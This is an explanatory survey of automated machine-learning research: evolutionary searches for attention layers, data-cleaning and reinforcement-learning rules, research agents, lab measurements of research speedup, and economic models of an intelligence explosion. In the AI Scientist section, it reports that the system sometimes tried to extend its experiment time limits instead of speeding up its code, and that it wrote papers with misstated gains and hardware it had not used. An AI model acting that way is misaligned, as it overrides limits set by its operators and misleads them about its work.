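ASI-Arch searched for a form of attention that needs less computation. A Transformer compares every word with every other word, so a text of 1,000 words takes about a million comparisons and one of 10,000 words takes 100 million. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention model. For each new word, DeltaNet checks what its memory already returns and corrects part of the error.

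Zhao and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the attention layer as program code. A language model also assessed whether each design was new before training, and its rating of the design's quality counted towards fitness. The group reported 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 GPU-hours (about 830 GPU-days), and claimed that 106 designs set a new state of the art.

Critics called the title hype because the experiments used models of only 20 million to 340 million weights and the gains were small. The group also plotted the number of winning designs against GPU-hours, found a nearly straight line and called it a scaling law for scientific discovery. But a search that learned nothing would also give a straight line if each trial had the same chance, here about 6%, of beating a fixed baseline.

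### ASI-Evolve

In *ASI-Evolve*, the same group (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) then applied a broader system to three parts of AI development. The system adds a store of notes from the research literature to the usual evolutionary loop, with about 150 notes for the attention search. It also adds an analyser, a language model that reads the full logs of each experiment and writes a short report for later rounds.

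| What the search changed | Test during the search | Final test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer | Models of 20 million, then 340 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | 0.97 points |
| Rules for cleaning training text | A language model's marks for 50 documents | 3 billion weights | 3.96 points |
| Reinforcement learning rule | A model with 4 billion weights | 14 billion weights | Up to 12.5 points on one test |

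The attention search also had 1,773 rounds and found 105 winners, so it appears to be the ASI-Arch search again, now with larger final tests. It is therefore not an independent confirmation. The group trained five of the designs at 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. These are the average scores for the best two and for three human designs:

| Design | Eight tests also used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
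|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| HierGateNet (search) | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet (search) | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The main comparison is in the last column, where FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beats DeltaNet by 0.34. These figures are test scores and don't measure speed, but New Atlas, in *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, took them to mean that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself.

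The comparison is weaker than it looks. On the six new tests, FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet shrinks to 0.25 points. Judging by its scores, one of these tests seems to have only 120 questions, so each answer is worth 0.8 points. Also, Mamba2's designers weren't trying to improve on DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet's designers were, and they reported that it beat both DeltaNet and Mamba2, but it comes last in this table. Differences of half a point may therefore reflect the training setup or luck.

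The winning designs send information along several paths, such as one for nearby words and one for DeltaNet's memory, and use gates to weight each path according to the content. In earlier versions of these gates, the weights had to add up to 1. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, so several can be fully open at once. The group classified only about 7% of the 105 winners as novel ideas, and the rest as drawing on the literature or earlier rounds.

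No one has shown that these results hold at the scale of frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4,000 times as much computation as the largest ASI-Evolve attention test. Xu and colleagues also point out that the system doesn't write code optimised for the hardware, so a design that looks efficient may run slower than a well-engineered human one.

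A result from Zhao and colleagues is another reason for caution. They built 97 ASI-Arch designs in two versions, one ordinary and one with spiking units, which communicate only through on-off pulses. Only about 65% of pairs of designs ranked in the same order in both versions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The versions differed in network type, not size, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the test conditions.

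### Data and learning rules

For training data, ASI-Evolve wrote separate rules for cleaning each kind of document, for example by removing leftover web code and duplicates. The search cleaned 500 sample documents at a time, and a language model compared 50 of them with the originals and gave marks from 1 to 10. The search trained no models. The chosen rules reduced a collection of 672 billion tokens to 504 billion.

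A model with 3 billion weights then averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 for a model trained on the uncleaned text. Four tests, three of them on general or medical knowledge, account for 88% of that gain. The score on MMLU, the best known of the four, rose from 27.5% to 46.1%. MMLU questions have four options, so the model trained on uncleaned text did barely better than guessing. The result is useful for a small model, but larger models already do better than guessing when trained on ordinary data, and nobody has shown how much the cleaning would help them.

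The third search started from GRPO, a rule for training language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to a question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the rewards. In 300 rounds the search found 10 rules that beat GRPO on the small model, and three of them still beat it on a model with 14 billion weights.

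One evolved rule compares each answer with every other answer instead of with the average, as GRPO does. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. GRPO gives each right answer a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the new rule limits each difference with a hyperbolic tangent, it gives 0.65 and −0.22. Both pairs have a ratio of 3 to −1, and the two rules' ratios match for any mix of right and wrong answers. With rewards of 0 or 1, the comparison therefore changes only how strongly the model learns from each question. Any other benefit must come from the rule's other parts, which set different limits for good and bad answers and randomly skip the most influential words.

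The 12.5-point gain was on a test that seems to have 40 questions, so it amounts to five more correct answers. On a 500-question test, the best rule gained 3.6 points. All these models are far smaller than frontier models.

People also chose what to search for. Xu Weixian, the lead author, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans," New Atlas reports. He described the system as a collaborator that quickly explores a direction people have set.

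### EvoTreeNAD

In the most recent example, EvoTreeNAD (September 2026), Yu and colleagues don't supply a starting network. One model proposes an idea, another writes the code, and each new network is added to a tree as the child of an earlier one.

The main new idea is to choose which branch to extend by rating each network on the average of the top quarter of scores in its family, meaning the network and all its descendants. Suppose one family has scores of 60, 90, 20 and 20, and another has four scores of 60. The second has the higher overall average, but the system extends the first because its top quarter, the single score of 90, is higher. Rating families by their single best score would make early luck permanent, because a maximum never falls. The top-quarter average can fall as a family grows, since a family of eight is rated on its two best scores.

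Yu and colleagues compared this rule with three alternatives on CIFAR-10, giving each three runs of 100 networks:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top scores in the family | 97.25% |
| Always continue from the best new child | 96.77% |
| Independent attempts | 96.71% |
| Average of the whole family | 96.32% |

All three runs of the new method beat all nine other runs, which would happen by chance about one time in 220. This is fairly good evidence that selection helps, although the gain is only half a point. The result fits the earlier finding that weaker models benefit more from evolution, since the test used a small language model, gpt-oss-20b.

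The best CIFAR-10 network has 7 million weights and took 0.63 GPU-days to find. Its error of 2.05% is hardly better than the 2.08% that ProxylessNAS, a search in a hand-designed space, had reached by 2019 with fewer weights. Yu and colleagues hid the data set's name from the language models, but models trained on thousands of image-classification papers can produce designs known to work without it. The method also did well on small medical images. It has not been tried on language models.

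Writing networks as free-form code can also produce many invalid designs. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a language model with 7 billion weights changed the widths of layers in small image classifiers. Of its 220 designs, 200 failed the basic checks, since changing one layer often requires matching changes in others. The best accuracy after one pass through the training images rose from 25.0% to 31.1%.

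### Faster systems around the model

Search has succeeded more easily with the software that runs AI models. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. One concerned mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The experts sit on different graphics processors, and a processor with several popular experts becomes a bottleneck. To prevent this, a balancing program has to copy popular experts and spread the load.

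DeepSeek's public program took about 540 milliseconds to balance the load. An unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds and balanced it equally well. OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's program and produced one that took 3.7 milliseconds, with the same balance. Cheng and colleagues call this five times as fast as the company's program, although they list it as only twice as fast in a summary table in the same paper.

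The search found the same method the company had, which is to assign experts to processors in a zigzag order. Suppose eight experts have loads of 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Assigning them to four processors in the same order twice gives totals of 12, 10, 8 and 6. Reversing the order in the second round gives each processor a total of 9. The company's program was not public, so it probably wasn't in the language model's training data.

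The search took five hours and cost less than $10. However, it evaluated candidates with a 168-line simulator, not a running model, and the paper doesn't show the gain in a frontier company's live system. The benefit would also depend on how often an operator rebalances. If that happens once a minute, saving 16 milliseconds each time saves less than 0.03% of the total time.

Some problems went less well. When the task was to compress a model's weights, the evolved program left the model's predictions 14.2% worse than the existing method did. Another problem was to order database transactions to reduce conflicts. When the program had to choose the order quickly, without knowing what each transaction would read or write, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published method, which the language model had probably seen in training. OpenEvolve did find a new method when the program could plan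 a whole batch in advance. It cut the total running time by 34% compared with the published method, which was designed for the stricter conditions.

Cheng and colleagues think the approach suits problems where the change affects a small, separate piece of code, a test reliably shows which version is better and whether it is still correct, and each test is quick and needs little compute. They don't recommend it for protocols spread across many machines, or for problems that a standard mathematical solver can handle. Testing model designs is slow and takes a lot of compute, which is why ASI-Evolve did most of its searching on models with 20 million weights.

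They also asked 31 PhD students in computer systems how they spend their time. Designing algorithms and evaluating them, the two stages that this kind of search automates, took up 41.6% of their time. If software did both instantly and the rest of the work stayed the same, a project would move about 1.7 times as fast.

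## How much machine learning research is automated by late 2026

An evolutionary search covers only the middle of a research project. Since about 2024, several groups have built more general research agents to do the other steps as well.

A research agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read papers, make plans, write and run programs, and examine the output. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program decides when to call the model, what to show it and which candidates survive. A research agent's model makes most of these decisions itself and can use evolutionary search as one of several tools.

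Suppose a network is two points more accurate when it trains on the easy examples first. A research agent can read the logs, notice that the new version also trained for longer, and repeat the comparison with equal training, but agents may not do this reliably.

### The AI Scientist

The best-known early attempt to automate research from idea to paper came from Sakana AI, the company behind the faulty CUDA kernels. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a small working program that people wrote, such as one that trains a small language model. The system proposes changes to the program and searches a database of papers to check whether they are new. It then edits the code, runs experiments, draws graphs and writes a paper, and an automated reviewer scores the result. Each paper cost about $15 to produce.

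The automated reviewer rated some of the papers good enough for a leading conference, but human readers found serious faults in them. Lu and colleagues point out that one paper described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement and named a type of graphics processor the system hadn't used. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

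Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the system independently in 2025. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Its novelty check accepted well-known ideas as new, and some of the text contained placeholders such as "Conclusions Here".

A second version, also from 2025, needed no starting program. It explored experiments as a tree, extending the promising ones and trying to repair those that crashed. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned.

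An automated system can write a paper that passes peer review at a workshop, though people chose which three papers to submit. Sakana says such workshops accept 60–70% of submissions, compared with 20–30% for the main conference, and it judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

### Who does each step

AI systems do far more research work in late 2026 than they did then. At the leading laboratories, the division of labour is roughly this:

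| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People |
| Proposing ideas and experiments | People, with suggestions from AI |
| Writing the code | Mostly AI, with people directing and reviewing |
| Running experiments to raise a fixed score | AI, sometimes for days without help |
| Running more open-ended experiments | AI, with frequent corrections from people |
| Interpreting the results | People, with help from AI |
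| Writing the paper | AI can write all of it, but people have to check it |

The evidence on how much machine learning research is automated is uneven. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies are measuring their own staff and products, and they sell the tools they are evaluating.

### Writing the code

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that the researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

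According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people probably typed less than 20%.

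The typical Anthropic engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

People still review the code, and Anthropic reports that their reviews have become a bottleneck. An automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on past code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website.

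### Experiments with a fixed score

Agents do best when someone has already defined success. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, without failing any of its correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This is much like an AlphaEvolve run, except that the model controls the loop.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

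Anthropic reported these figures itself, and it notes that the possible speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up a piece of Gemini's training code that experts had already tuned by 23%. The factor of 52 therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same program.

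In April 2026, Anthropic published a test that gave agents more freedom. The question was whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

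Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

This is the strongest published example of agents carrying out an AI safety project, but the comparison favours them because the two people worked for a week, perhaps 80 hours in total, which is a tenth of the agents' time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Chen Yueh-Han and others similarly reported in August 2026 that automated researchers did well on problems with clear scores.

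Agents can also repeat other people's experiments. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic says the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum in 15 months. Reproducing a result is easier than producing a new one, because the expected answer is already in the paper.

### Deciding what to try and what to believe

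There is much less evidence that AI systems can choose a good research direction. Anthropic searched its researchers' work sessions from January to March 2026 for points where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or the suggested one was better.

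Suggestions from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won at 51% of the moments, and those from Mythos Preview won at 64%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points because there were only 129 moments.

The test also used only moments when the person had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, the model would give the better suggestion more than half the time only if people chose badly at over two-thirds of such moments. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of improvement and does not claim that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

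Kirgis and others tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and others repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

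Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have judged harshly because they had their own answers. Still, they were probably the best-qualified judges. Their verdict is better evidence about complete research projects than the training-code task, which is scored by time.

Newer models seem to have the same weakness in related work. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, summarises a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on its index of general capability.

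### An automated intern and a share of 26%

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities, judge the ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up a model. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

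By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher's daily use would have cost a customer over $600. Both figures measure how much the agents run rather than how much they achieve, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment still adds a full workday to the total.

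OpenAI's data on success are more useful. OpenAI used a language model to sort the agents' tasks by how long each would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. This seems to fall short of what most people would call automated, although human interns also need help.

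The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The agents may still have improved. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, the overall success rate can stay the same while the rate at each level of difficulty rises.

OpenAI also classified its agents' output by research activity. National job statistics are too vague for this. Epoch AI points out that one task listed for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". OpenAI therefore used Epoch's more detailed list of six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

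That share is a poor measure of who does the planning, because planning would produce little text even if agents did all of it. Deciding which of two experiments to run may take one sentence, while the code for the chosen experiment takes hundreds of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities is stronger evidence.

Anthropic assigns its research work to levels according to how much Claude contributes. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise Claude at this level, and *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that no work reached the level above it, full autonomy. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so Claude was in effect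 assessing itself. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentage depends on where the raters draw the line between helping and leading.

### How much faster the research goes

A laboratory can automate many tasks without making discoveries much faster, because the remaining tasks may hold it up. In the system card, the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic reported a gain in its research speed but no sustained doubling. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

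The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They measured progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is much less than the other measures of speed at Anthropic would suggest:

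| Measure | Factor | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 | Anthropic |
| Median estimate by 130 research staff of their own output, compared with having no AI (March 2026) | about 4 | The staff |
| Average estimate by users of the best internal model (autumn 2026) | about 12 | The staff, through informal polls and interviews |
| Growth of the capability index, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.9 | METR |

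The first three factors measure how much individuals produce, or think they produce, while the last measures how quickly the models improve. People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a good reason not to take the factor of 12 literally.

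METR's own estimate is uncertain too. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI systems perform best.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance alone would have multiplied it by roughly 1.7 to 1.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

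Most of this speedup seems to come from people using AI as an assistant, as Anthropic's index also suggests. Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For research to be about twice as fast, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic left METR free to reach its own conclusions, so the report is more independent than Anthropic's own figures, but readers have to trust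 METR's judgement.

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

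In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

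On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this decision was "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it appeared in a filing for Anthropic's public share sale. A company selling shares has a reason to describe its progress as fast, but it also faces legal penalties for false statements.

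Even a real doubling of speed would not mean that AI systems do the research alone. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI still couldn't build its own successor but might soon be able to.

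## Whether automated research can speed itself up

An AI system that could build its own successor might build one that is better at the job, and the successor could then do the same. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that this process would lead to an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. His argument has four steps:

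1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design better machines than people can, and people had managed to design the machine itself.
4. Its successor could design something better still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Marcus quotes this condition in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

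The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If the first machine gains 10 points on some scale and each later machine gains half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. Lenat had hoped that Eurisko's heuristics would keep finding better heuristics, but the discoveries gradually stopped. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* therefore treats the return on reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much further a system improves when it applies its gains to the next round of design.

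### A model of the loop

Economists can express that return in an equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. One way to write it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

- A is the quality of AI software. It doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train.
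- The left-hand side is the growth rate of A.
- R is research effort, and c is a constant.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for the same effort.

As long as people do the research, R depends on how many researchers a company hires. If AI does all of it, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers, then R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

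Take β = 1. If λ is 1.2, a doubling of A multiplies the effect of research by 2^1.2, or 2.30, and makes ideas twice as hard to find. The growth rate goes up by a factor of 1.15, and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If λ is 0.8, the factor is 0.87 and the next doubling takes 15% longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
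|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being accurate before then. At r = 0.8 there is no explosion, but the software still becomes about a thousand times better in 20 years.

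### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured λ and β separately inside an AI company, but their ratio, r, is easier to estimate. If research effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have been just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. They assume that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which is exactly the threshold.

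The estimate depends heavily on the figure used for software. Published figures for the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If effort triples each year, r is 0.4 with the lowest figure and 2.1 with the highest, so the published evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1.

Evidence from other industries shows that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find a similar pattern in AI, where each unit of progress has cost more than the last. This evidence only shows that β is above zero, so progress could still accelerate if AI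 increased research effort fast enough.

### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so better AI raises research effort by less than in the simple model. To estimate how much less, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of the index METR used at Anthropic. By their figures, doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

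Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. They expect the gain per point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

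They call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. Staff probably overestimate their speedup, which would make the loop weaker than calculated. But if software efficiency improves tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so the same 9% is enough to exceed it.

A single round can also save little time. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If every round saved another 1%, it would take 69 rounds to double the training speed, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Those rounds would take about ten weeks at one a day, or about 17 years at one every three months.

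The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives a more typical rate for human work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. The average improvement increased speed by 4.4%, so about 16 of them doubled it. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed had taken people roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, a doubling takes about 1,100 hours. METR also gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast version, but AI agents had made only small contributions by then.

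*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) had described a possible reason. It compares an agent to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. The robot saves people a lot of work at first, but its contribution levels off once only the high apples are left. A better model is like a taller robot, so whether progress continues depends on how fast the robots grow compared with how fast the apples run out.

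### The shortage of computing power

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that research needs experiments, which run on chips, and better software can't make more chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

Suppose research effort is the square root of the number of researchers times the number of chips. If a company runs 100 times as many AI researchers on the same chips, its effort grows only 10-fold. This halves λ in the growth model, so an r of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the acceleration disappears. If every idea needed a fixed amount of computing to test, and all the chips were already busy, the extra researchers would add nothing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for chips, using changes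 in their relative prices, but the result was inconclusive.

One reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When training efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. This helps only if researchers can learn what they need from models of that ability. If they have to test ideas on the largest models, and those keep growing, the growth uses up the saved compute. Automated searches have often favored methods that did well in small tests but not at larger scale. Lion, for example, fell behind AdamW on larger language models.

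Some improvements also work only with more computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's ability is

$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

where T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T grows too. They cite evidence that past progress did favour large models, though the real effect is weaker than in this formula.

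AI may also speed up only part of the work, and the rest would then limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts.

Another reply is that better AI earns money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

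The basic model behind the six-year figure makes the strong assumption that tasks only people can do won't hold back everything else, as World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains. If the loops are only just strong enough, growth can also take many decades to become dramatic. Money doesn't always buy chips promptly, either. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

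Time is a further limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example with r = 1.2, the 20th doubling takes 26 days and the 40th takes less than two days. A company that has to train and test a large model in each round can't work that fast. Ord points out that growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, a possibility most of the debate has neglected.

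### What people concluded in 2026

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas by their figures less than twice as strong would be enough. His reasons for doubt are that OpenAI's agents can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, faster progress would need exponentially more computing and money, and progress had shown no sign of accelerating. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

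METR's study of Anthropic, published two months later, found that the pace had nearly doubled, which weakens the last of these reasons. As thezvi notes, the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, with the release of Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

METR also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would stop progress within 12 months. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it is.

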